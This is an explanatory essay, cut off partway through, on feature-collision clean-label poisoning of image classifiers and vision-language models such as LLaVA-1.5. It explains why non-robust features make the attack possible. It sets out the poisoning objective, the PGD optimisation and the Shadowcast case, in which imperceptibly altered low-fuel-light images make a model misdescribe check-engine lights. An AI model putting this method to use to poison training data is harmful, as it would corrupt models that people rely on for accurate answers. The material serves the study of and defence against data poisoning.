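# Non-robust features as an explanation for feature-collision image poisons

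## How a feature-collision poison works and what needs explaining

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A feature-collision poison is a training image that looks like one thing to people, but that the model converts into almost the same numbers as an image of something else. Its label or caption correctly describes what a person sees, which makes it a "clean-label" poison. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) described the method for image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Shadowcast* to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary prose.

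In one case in *Shadowcast*, Xu and colleagues took photographs of low-fuel dashboard lights, changed the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, captioned the results as low-fuel lights and added them to a training set. The trained model then responded to ordinary photographs of check-engine lights with advice to refuel. The leading explanation for how such small changes can have this effect is that image models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict what a picture shows but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse.

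### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image x into a list of numbers, F(x). These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and that point is the image's embedding. Two images collide when their embeddings are nearly the same.

The encoder in the dashboard case comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that are trained together. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings as the similarity score. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false pairs. Radford and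 colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step compares every image with 32,767 wrong captions.

Photographs of check-engine lights tend to have similar captions, so this procedure should bring their embeddings together and keep them apart from those of low-fuel lights. It doesn't directly reward the encoder for giving similar embeddings to images with similar pixels. Radford and colleagues augmented the training images only with random square crops, so the encoder was never trained to keep its output steady under small pixel changes chosen to disrupt it as much as possible.

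A vision-language model feeds the output of an encoder of this kind into a language model. LLaVA, an early and much-copied example described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), multiplies the output of CLIP's image encoder by a trained matrix, the projection. The resulting vectors are the same size as those that represent words inside the language model, which receives them along with the user's question. LLaVA-1.5, the version in the dashboard case, replaces the matrix with a small neural network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). In both versions, everything the language model gets from the picture comes through the embedding.

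*Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels and outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The output therefore has about 590,000 numbers, while the image has about 339,000 (three colour values per pixel). The classifier that Shafahi and colleagues attacked reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, which could partly explain its collisions, because many images have to share an embedding. This explanation doesn't work for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder outputs more numbers than it takes in, although it may still discard information. Even when some possible images must collide, there may be no collision close enough to a given photograph for the change to be invisible.

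LLaVA also takes its vectors from a grid covering the image, from or just before the encoder's last layer. CLIP's training compares captions with a single summary vector for the whole image, so it shapes the grid vectors only indirectly.

### Two ways of writing the objective

Shafahi and colleagues start from two pictures. One is the base image b, which the poison will go on resembling. The other is the target image t, whose embedding the poison will imitate. They then look for the image x that minimises

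‖F(x) − F(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

F is the embedding, the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer, just before the layer that assigns classes. The first term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the poison and the target, and the second is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and the base. The constant β sets how much visible change is accepted for a given reduction in embedding distance.

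A penalty of this sort is a soft limit. If a noticeable blotch brings the embedding close enough to the target, the minimum will include the blotch. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, point out that in practice the penalty does not guarantee a picture that still matches its label, and that a hard cap on the change is preferable. Shafahi and colleagues had tried a cap too, in an appendix. *Shadowcast* uses the capped form from the start:

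minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

In the dashboard case, x_p is the poison, x_d is the photograph of a low-fuel light from which it is made, and x_o is a photograph of a check-engine light. The expression ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on that change. Xu and colleagues set ε at 8/255. Image files usually store each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Although each change is small, all 339,000 values can change at once, and each can go up or down independently.

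Both formulas describe what a good poison is without describing how to find one. For the capped version the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. An encoder is a differentiable function, so calculus gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a slight change would bring the embedding nearer to the target's. PGD moves all the values a little way in those directions, puts back inside the budget any that have strayed out of it, and repeats. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, who use the same capped objective in work on image generators, write one step as

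x ← Π( x − λ ∇ₓ ‖F(x) − F(t)‖² )

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, λ the length of the step and Π the return to the budget. Ordinary training uses gradients in much the same way, except that there the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Nothing in the objective requires the perturbation to look like a faint check-engine light, or like anything at all. Whatever pattern lowers the distance will do.

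### The low-fuel light, step by step

To make the poisons, Xu and colleagues collected roughly 200 photographs of each kind of light and paired them at random, so that each low-fuel photograph would be made to imitate a particular check-engine photograph. The finished poisons still show a fuel gauge with its warning lit, and their captions match. One caption describes an instrument panel "displaying a low fuel light on the fuel gauge" and adds that this is the driver's signal to refill. Someone comparing the image and caption by eye would have no reason to reject them.

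Xu and colleagues then added the poisons to a set of 3,500 ordinary images with detailed descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the result. This stage, visual instruction tuning, teaches a model to respond to images from worked examples. When the model trains on a poison, its language model receives an embedding much like a check-engine light's, together with a text about low fuel, and its weights shift to make that text more likely given that embedding. When a user later submits an unmodified photograph of a check-engine light, its embedding is close to the poison's, so the model produces the text about low fuel.

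The published answers come from a model whose training data included 100 poisons. Asked "What does this warning light mean?" about a photograph of a check-engine light, a model trained on clean data identified the light and explained that it signals a problem with the engine or the emission controls. The poisoned model answered that fuel was low and the car would soon need refuelling. In a second photograph, the light was the word CHECK in orange. The clean model read the word and interpreted it correctly, while the poisoned model reported an orange low-fuel light. The poisoned model got the colour right, so its answer still depended partly on the image.

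The poisons cause errors on check-engine lights, although none of them depicts one. Every poison depicts a low-fuel light and has a true caption about low-fuel lights.

### Why the encoder has to stay frozen

The poison works only if it has the same embedding during training as when it was made. This holds in LLaVA because Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen in both training stages. They trained only the projection in the first stage, then the projection and the language model together in the second. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) cites stability and less overfitting to the early training tasks as the reasons for freezing the encoder. Xu and colleagues followed the official LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which also freezes the encoder.

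With the encoder frozen, training cannot move the poison's embedding, which nearly coincides with a check-engine light's. To fit the poison, the trainable parts of the model must change to output "low fuel" for that embedding, so they also output "low fuel" for genuine check-engine lights with nearby embeddings. If the encoder could change as well, training could instead move the poison's embedding back among the low-fuel lights, where the caption is already correct, without changing the captions for check-engine lights.

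Shafahi and colleagues observed both outcomes in classifiers. In one experiment, they froze all but the last layer of the InceptionV3 network and trained that layer to separate dogs from fish. A single poison turned the boundary between the two classes by 23 degrees on average, enough to leave the target image on the wrong side. In the other, they retrained every layer of a much smaller network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a frog as the base image and an airplane as the target. Before retraining, the embeddings of the poison and target overlapped, as intended. Afterwards, the poison's embedding was back among those of the frogs, the target's was still among those of the airplanes, and the boundary had hardly moved. To make the attack work in this setting, they needed dozens of poisons, each with a faint copy of the target image blended in.

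The comparison between frozen and trainable encoders is imperfect because the networks and images differ. In the frozen experiment, the last layer also had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples, so it could easily fit almost any poison. But the poison's return to its own class was observed directly within one experiment, so that finding does not depend on the comparison. Applying it to vision-language models means extrapolating from small classifiers to much larger systems. This seems safe, because the trainable parts of LLaVA receive information about the image only through its embedding.

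Shafahi and colleagues' interpretation of the result is more open to question. They say the poison exploits "imperfections" in the network's early layers, and that retraining on the poison corrects them. This explanation attributes collisions to flaws in the network rather than to any real regularity in the images. The experiment fits another explanation equally well: retraining may have taught the network to stop relying on a pattern that had been useful until it indicated the wrong class in a poison.

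Frozen encoders are common outside LLaVA. Duan and colleagues attacked reward models, which score generated pictures to guide the training of image generators. They note that most reward models build on a frozen or partly frozen CLIP or the similar encoder BLIP. However, feature collision does not always work. It did poorly in *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) on preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

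### What the papers call the two images

The word "target" is confusing in this literature because it sounds like the result the attacker wants. In *Poison Frogs* it means the image that the model will get wrong. Xu and colleagues instead say that the model's answer changes from the "original" concept (check-engine light) to the "destination" concept (low-fuel light). But the poison's embedding moves the other way, from the destination concept to near the original one.

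| Work | Base image: perturbed, keeps its appearance | Target image: its embedding is imitated |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | base instance | target instance |
| Xu and colleagues | image of the destination concept (x_d) | image of the original concept (x_o) |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | sample from the base class | target sample |
| Duan and colleagues | base image | target image |
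| In the dashboard case | low-fuel light | check-engine light |

"Base" and "target" are the more common pair of terms. Jian and Yang even use them for *Shadowcast*'s photographs of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with Biden as base and Trump as target. The terms are unambiguous as long as they describe what happens to the images, not what the attacker wants, which varies between papers. Duan and colleagues want the image generator to produce the target concept, whereas the attacker in *Poison Frogs* wants the target image to be misclassified. De Gaspari and colleagues define the base class as the one that the target sample will wrongly receive, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the "target class" as the class the attacker wants the model to choose.

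### Three facts to explain

Any explanation has to account for how a change that nobody can see moves the embedding so far. The clean LLaVA-1.5 can distinguish the two warning lights, so its encoder's output carries the difference between them. Yet altering each pixel value by no more than 8 steps in 255 overrides enough of that difference to corrupt the training. For one of their encoders, Duan and colleagues found that the gap between poison and target fell steeply as the allowed pixel change grew, then levelled off at around 8/255.

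The attacker picks a concept beforehand and moves the image's embedding to it. Sensitivity alone doesn't explain this, because an encoder could be so unstable that small changes to the low-fuel light moved its embedding at random. Shafahi and colleagues used each of 1,099 test photographs of dogs and fish as a target, making a new poison each time, and every attempt succeeded. The concepts need not look alike. Other *Shadowcast* tasks give photographs of healthy meals embeddings like those of hamburgers and fries, and photographs of children playing football embeddings like those of children playing video games. So small changes to a photograph seem able to move its embedding to many different concepts, and it is not obvious why.

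The poisons also work beyond the particular images and encoder used to make them. Each poisoned low-fuel light imitates one check-engine photograph, but the tuned model also gets check-engine photographs wrong that weren't used to make the poisons. This could be because check-engine photographs cluster so tightly in feature space that an image near one is near most of them. Transfer between encoders is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues made poisons with the encoders of two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and these still worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well. A perturbation that exploited only the quirks of one encoder's weights should have little effect on an encoder with different weights. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to "adversarial transferability", the known tendency of such perturbations to work on models they were not made for, but this doesn't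 explain why the perturbations transfer.

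## What theory says about why small pixel changes move a representation

Feature collisions were demonstrated before the poisons that use them. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) perturbed one photograph until a classifier gave it nearly the same embedding as an unrelated target photograph, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 steps in 255. In 95 of 100 random pairs, the classifier, an early network called CaffeNet, gave the perturbed photograph the target's label. Even with a limit of 5 steps, the perturbation reduced the distance between the two embeddings by at least 20% in 99.9% of pairs.

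Sabour and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the embeddings of natural images around each target, and the embeddings of perturbed images fitted it well. They found no sign that the perturbations had pushed embeddings into an empty region that no photograph reaches, which could in principle also change the label. An explanation of collisions therefore has to cover why the embedding ends up among those of natural images.

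### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The leading explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their subject is adversarial examples, images that a model gets wrong because of a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. They consider a task with two classes, so the label y of an image x is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, on a scale that gives it mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over the data, they define three kinds:

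- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. Its value correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf_δ y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ. Here δ ranges over the permitted perturbations, and "inf" picks the most damaging one for each image. The correlation survives the attack.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

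Ordinary training minimises a loss that falls as the model's weighted sum of features better matches the labels. This loss does not account for perturbations, so training gives weight to a pattern that small pixel changes can disrupt as readily as to a robust one that predicts equally well. Adversarial training, the usual remedy, instead minimises the highest loss that any permitted perturbation of each image can cause.

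The definitions apply to embeddings because Ilyas and colleagues take a network's features to be the activations in its second-to-last layer, the same activations that Shafahi and colleagues design their poisons to match. An embedding is then a list of features, some robust and some not. A small perturbation can give the non-robust features values typical of another class while barely changing the robust ones.

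The theory also offers a reason why perturbations transfer between models. Two models trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features should affect both. Sabour and colleagues' results only partly fit this. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images that collided in one network, but they usually did not assign the target image's label.

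### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues study the idea in a case simple enough for proofs. The two classes are Gaussian clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the points spread in each direction. A learner that estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood then classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so a direction in which the points hardly vary gets a large weight even if the class means differ only slightly along it. This weighting is sensible because a small difference that is nearly always present is strong evidence of the class.

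The attacker's limit is on ordinary distance, measured in pixel values, but the classifier responds to Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations of the data. A small change in pixel values can therefore be a large change in Mahalanobis distance.

A two-coordinate example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the class means are ±(1, 0.1), the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. (Ilyas and colleagues' theorems limit the overall length of the perturbation, but a per-coordinate limit is closer to the one on a poison.) The weights are the means divided by the variances, 1/1 and 0.1/0.0025, or (1, 40). The embedding divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that ordinary distance between embeddings equals Mahalanobis distance between inputs. The table shows a point that starts at the mean of the positive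 class and moves by 0.2 towards the negative class in each coordinate.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Score after | 0.8 | −4 | −3.2 |
| Embedding before | 1 | 2 | |
| Embedding after | 0.8 | −2 | |
| Opposite class mean, as an embedding | −1 | −2 | |
| Distance to it before | 2 | 4 | 4.47 |
| Distance to it after | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

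The score changes sign, and the classifier's accuracy under this attack falls from about 99% to about 8%. The embedding's distance to the opposite class mean falls from 4.47 to 1.8, about 40% of the original. All of the remaining distance is in the first coordinate, the robust one, because the perturbed point matches the opposite class mean in the second.

By the formal definitions, the second coordinate has a usefulness of 0.89, which falls to −0.89 under attack. The first has a usefulness of 0.71, which falls to 0.57. The second coordinate is brittle, but it is the better predictor. A classifier that ignored it would be right only 84% of the time, so ordinary training favors using it.

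A real poison has to match one particular image, not a class mean. In the second coordinate, two random points from opposite classes lie 4 standard deviations apart on average, and the budget covers exactly 4, so the attacker can close the gap for half of all pairs. In the first coordinate, the typical gap is 2 and the budget covers 0.2, so most pairs stay well apart.

The example assumes that a trained encoder divides each pattern by its standard deviation. The weights (1, 40) follow from maximum likelihood, but no theorem guarantees this scaling. An encoder that compressed the second coordinate would be harder to push into a collision.

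Ilyas and colleagues' first theorem generalises the mismatch between the two distances. They consider an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, and they find that the attack raises the loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where d is the number of coordinates and tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. For a given total variance, this is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the two distances then agree up to a constant. With C at 800, the variances in the example give an increase of about 3.0. Spreading the same total variance evenly over both coordinates would reduce it to 0.01.

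The formula contains Σ but not μ. It measures how badly the perturbed points fit the Gaussian model, and a direction with little variance raises it whether or not that direction helps tell the classes apart. Ilyas and colleagues say this mismatch corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features. That holds for the example because its second coordinate has different means in the two classes, but the theorem would also hold for a direction that predicts nothing.

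Their second theorem describes adversarial training. The learner still finds the true mean, but in place of Σ it settles on

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. The effect is to treat low-variance directions as noisier than they are. If λ is 10, for instance, the weights in the example change from (1, 40) to about (0.84, 0.85). Rescaling the embedding to match, the same perturbation now leaves a remaining distance of 0.86 instead of 0.40, so collision becomes much harder.

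The model can also explain why perturbations look odd. The class means in the example differ mostly in the first coordinate, but the ordinary classifier's weights point almost entirely along the second and make an angle of 83 degrees with the line between the means. An attacker who follows those weights therefore adds very little of what visibly separates the classes. The angle is about 40 degrees for the adversarially trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues' third theorem generalizes this for the least favourable class means.

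### Explanations without predictive patterns

Several older accounts explain why small perturbations work without assuming that the perturbed pattern predicts anything. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. If the weights have average absolute value m, the score rises by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

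LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in 339,000 values, so with a budget of 8/255, the total change in the score is about 10,600 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 18 times the average weight, if the weights are all of similar size. This explains why images can withstand a lot of random noise but still be vulnerable to a chosen perturbation that is no larger.

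Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are linear enough for the same sum to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. As evidence, they show that a single step of the fast gradient sign method can fool many networks. The step changes each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the unperturbed score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the change and the score stays constant. They tested this by enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. The perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before, despite the 50-fold increase in pixels. They also built a task in which linearity does not make a classifier vulnerable to small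 changes. One half of each image is random noise, and the other half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to rely on the second half, so an attacker has to visibly lighten a black half to change the classification.

Both sides are right about different images. A linear classifier's decision boundary lies at a distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from the image, so a small perturbation is enough when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes. If the weights match something prominent in the image, as in the black-and-white task, w·x is large and the perturbation has to be visible. If the weights follow a pattern that is faint in the image, w·x is small and the perturbation can be invisible. Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding faint patterns, so Tanay and Griffin's test shows that having many pixels is not enough by itself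 to make an invisible perturbation possible. The linear account correctly describes how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't explain why training would put so much weight on faint patterns.

It is also doubtful that networks are as linear as the account requires. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. It presents this as refuting the linear account's basic assumption. The finding does refute exact linearity, but neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, and then many small changes would still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues describe. Ilyas and colleagues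 raise a more damaging objection, that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

A different argument relies only on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.003. A random image on a sphere therefore lies very close to any flat boundary through the centre. This is an example of concentration of measure. Ilyas and colleagues summarise the argument as showing that, for certain data distributions, every possible boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust.

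They object that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, so geometry alone can't rule robustness out. Photographs are also very unlike random points on a sphere. The geometric argument is also incomplete for collisions, because it places some class boundary near each image without specifying the class on the other side, while a poison has to reach one particular image's embedding.

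*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related argument that perturbations changing only a few pixels are a natural by-product of any network that divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this argument does not account for how far each pixel has to move or whether the result is still a valid image. This objection matters here because the budget on a poison limits how much each pixel can change but allows any number of pixels to change.

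### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin offer their own explanation of where the weight on faint patterns could come from. They observe that images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to cut through that part in the right place, but it also extends beyond it, where no data constrain its angle. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies close to the data, so that a small step off the data crosses it.

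They measure how far the boundary leans from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean. If the boundary passes near the midpoint between the means, the strength of the adversarial examples is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. Leaning along a direction in which the data vary little barely reduces accuracy. In one calculation, the variance is 1 in the main direction and one millionth in the other. Turning the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the class assigned to only 0.2% of the points, but it shrinks the distance from a typical point to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

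Tanay and Griffin give two reasons why a classifier's decision boundary may tilt. The tilt can improve accuracy, in which case the resulting adversarial examples are a side effect of a better classifier. It can also be greater than accuracy requires, which they attribute to overfitting and propose to correct with regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

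The two-coordinate example falls on the first side of this line. Its weights (1, 40) point 83 degrees away from those of the nearest-centroid classifier and raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. The example would fall on the other side if the second coordinate had a mean of 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.001, so that it carried no information about the label. A classifier with weights (1, 40) would then get 84% right, just as it would if it ignored that coordinate. But a change of 0.2 in each coordinate would take its average score from 1 to −7.2.

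The altered case is an adversarial bug, a weakness of one model's weights that corresponds to no predictive pattern in the data. Nothing in the data would lead another model trained on it to give that coordinate the same weight, or even the same sign, so the perturbation should not transfer. Transfer is therefore one way to tell the two cases apart. Ilyas and colleagues make a related argument that boundary tilting is not a full explanation. In their experiments, models learned to classify ordinary images from perturbations alone, which overfitting would not allow.

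### What counting dimensions leaves open

The accounts so far concern a single score, whereas a collision has to match hundreds of numbers at once. For a small perturbation δ, calculus gives the approximation

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, use it to analyse CLIP and a related encoder, ImageBind. They report that unnoticeable changes can bring an image's embedding into line with that of any chosen image.

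A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while its pooled embedding, the single vector that summarises the image, has several hundred, say 768. J then has 768 rows and 150,528 columns, so at least 149,760 independent perturbation directions leave the embedding unchanged to a first approximation. Unless some rows of J are redundant, every small shift of the embedding is possible, and many different perturbations produce each one. The attacker can start from any of these perturbations and keep the pixel changes small by adding a suitable combination of the directions that leave the embedding unchanged.

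This count does not explain why small pixel changes move a representation. Consider a crude encoder that divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and outputs the average red, green and blue of each square. It also has 768 outputs and 149,760 neutral directions. But if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, no average can change by more than 8/255. The resulting thumbnail of a low-fuel light therefore still looks like a low-fuel light, and no invisible perturbation will turn its embedding into that of a check-engine light.

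The size of the perturbation depends on how strongly the encoder amplifies each pattern. Any J can be broken down into perpendicular perturbation patterns, each of which shifts the embedding in a direction of its own and by its own factor, called a singular value. If the required shift has a component Δᵢ along the i-th direction, where the factor is sᵢ, the shortest perturbation that produces it has length

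‖δ‖ = √(Σᵢ (Δᵢ/sᵢ)²)

A budget of 8/255 allows a change with a total length of at most 12.2 for a 224-pixel image, reached only if every pixel value moves by the full amount. So a collision is feasible when the directions that separate the two images mostly have large factors. Salman and colleagues point out that the largest factor sets an upper bound on how fast the embedding can change. That bound is too loose for a poison, because its embedding has to move towards a particular target and a large factor in some other direction doesn't help.

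In the two-coordinate example, the factors are 1 and 20. The budget of 0.2 therefore moves the embedding by 0.2 in the robust coordinate, where the gap is 2, and by 4 in the brittle one, where the gap is also 4. According to the non-robust-features account, an encoder has large factors in the directions that separate concepts because training amplifies faint patterns that help distinguish them. Overfitting could also produce large factors, but it doesn't explain why they would occur in those directions.

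LLaVA-1.5's encoder, by contrast, outputs more numbers than it takes in, so small perturbations can't produce most conceivable shifts of the grid, whatever their size within the range where the approximation holds. A poison made against the full grid should therefore come close to its target without matching it. The approximation also becomes less accurate over the length of a real perturbation, because J changes as the image changes. PGD handles this by recalculating the gradient at every step.

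### The dispute over the definition

The altered example, whose second coordinate is useless for prediction, shows a problem with the formal definition of a non-robust feature. If the classifier's whole score, x₁ + 40x₂, is treated as a single feature, it counts as useful and non-robust because its correlation with the label is 0.71 and an attack can reverse that correlation. But the correlation comes from the first coordinate, which is robust, and the attack succeeds because of the second, which doesn't predict the label.

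Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised this objection in a published discussion of Ilyas and colleagues' paper. For a linear feature with weights a, he shows that the usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖_*/‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the ordinary correlation with the label. In the second term, ‖a‖_* is the furthest that a perturbation of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum varies over the data. Goh computed both terms for a set of basic linear features of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs. The fine-grained features were less useful and less robust, and no feature in the set seemed to be useful but not robust.

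Goh constructs useful, non-robust features in two ways. The first adds up many brittle features, each nearly useless alone, that together predict well. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' sum of tiny changes, except that this sum carries information about the label. The second mixes a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one, as in x₁ + 40x₂. Goh calls the result contamination and regards it as a flaw in the definition of such features.

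Ilyas and colleagues concede the point about the definition but deny that it affects their conclusion. Their formulas do not distinguish useless components from predictive ones, so their defence rests on experiments in which they perturb images towards a new class and train a fresh model on them with the new label. If the perturbation had flipped only a useless component, the predictive component would still belong to the old class. The fresh model would then learn to link it with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary images, which is not what they found.

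Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition "vacuous". On his reading, every data distribution has non-robust features, so finding them reveals nothing about the data. For any robust feature f, one can construct a feature f′ that matches f on every image that could occur naturally and reverses it on all others. If a tiny perturbation can always produce an image that would never occur naturally, f′ is as useful as f but not at all robust. This feature matters only if some model would learn it, which is a fact about models rather than the data.

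Nakkiran prefers to divide the perturbation itself, picturing the gradient that standard PGD follows as having two components. One runs along the set of natural images towards the other class and carries real features. The other points off that set in a more or less random direction and exploits bugs.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to comments on their original paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answer Nakkiran's examples of bugs but do not address the charge of vacuity. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they accept that overfitting and high-dimensional geometry can also cause them. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so models would remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also accept that the data may not be the only cause, since some brittle features might be learnable only by certain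 kinds of network. In reply to Goh, they call a better definition an important task for future research.

That concession weakens much of Nakkiran's charge, because the claim now concerns features that networks learn from natural images rather than every function one could write down. But the charge still changes what counts as evidence about collisions. Showing that a perturbation reverses a useful feature isn't enough, since a contaminated feature would pass that test. The part that the perturbation changes has to be predictive on its own. The second coordinate is predictive in the original example but not in the altered one, although the score can change sign under the same budget in both.

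### Captions in place of labels

All of these definitions rely on a label with two possible values, or at most a short list of classes, but CLIP learned from captions. A natural extension is to replace the label y with some property g of the caption c, such as whether it mentions a warning light, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Ilyas and colleagues do not give this extension. An image feature f is useful for that property if E[f(x)·g(c)] ≥ ρ over true pairs of images and captions. It is robustly useful if E[inf_δ f(x+δ)·g(c)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

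Training on captions instead of class labels greatly enlarges the set of useful features. A classifier of trucks and frogs gains nothing from recognising a place, a brand or a style of photography, but captions mention all of these. The model must rule out many wrong captions at each training step, so almost any pattern that narrows the choice will lower the loss. Some of these patterns could be very faint. For example, if one shop's product photographs shared both a compression pattern and a way of wording captions, the compression pattern would be useful in the formal sense, though it has nothing to do with the products. Captions also make additional robust features useful, so a larger set of useful patterns doesn't by itself make the brittle ones a larger share of the embedding.

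Training does not reward CLIP for learning distinctions that captions leave out. If people who post dashboard photographs rarely name the warning lights, training would have done little to teach CLIP faint patterns specific to low-fuel and check-engine lights. A collision between images of the two lights would then have to use patterns that CLIP learned for other purposes, such as reading symbols or telling one kind of machinery from another. The poison's own caption does not affect which patterns the encoder learns, because it reaches the model only after the encoder's weights are frozen.

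Captions also tend to describe what people can see, and much of that is robust. An embedding that records the visible content of a photograph should therefore resist a complete collision, as the first coordinate does in the Gaussian example. If the non-robust-features account is right, a perturbation should close most of the gap in the non-robust directions and little of it in the robust ones. The remaining distance of 0.40 in the example follows from numbers chosen for simplicity, and the theory does not predict the distance for a CLIP-style encoder.

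## Experiments that train new models on perturbed images

A perturbation can reverse a useful feature by changing only a useless part of it, so a test has to separate the perturbation's changes from the rest of the image. Ilyas and colleagues did this by training new classifiers on altered images and testing them on ordinary photographs. They made four training sets from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. In three of them, an image's visible content is either unrelated to its label or misleading about it, so a new classifier can do well on ordinary photographs only by learning mainly from the alterations. The fourth, the robust set, is for comparison.

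### Training on collided images

The non-robust set consists of feature collisions. Ilyas and colleagues made it as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Its activations for an image x in the second-to-last layer are g(x).
2. They took a training image x with its label y, and picked another training image x₀ at random, whatever its class.
3. Starting from x₀, they changed the pixels by gradient descent to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖, where x_r is the changed image. This took 1,000 steps, and the only limit on the pixels was that the result had to be a valid image.
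4. They added x_r to the new training set with the label y.

This is the objective from *Poison Frogs* with β set to 0. The starting image x₀ is the base image and x is the target image. The method differs from clean-label poisoning in the label it gives the perturbed image, as the table shows for a truck image perturbed to match a frog's features.

| | Looks like | Has the embedding of | Label |
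|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the non-robust set | truck | frog | frog |
| Clean-label poison | truck | frog | truck |

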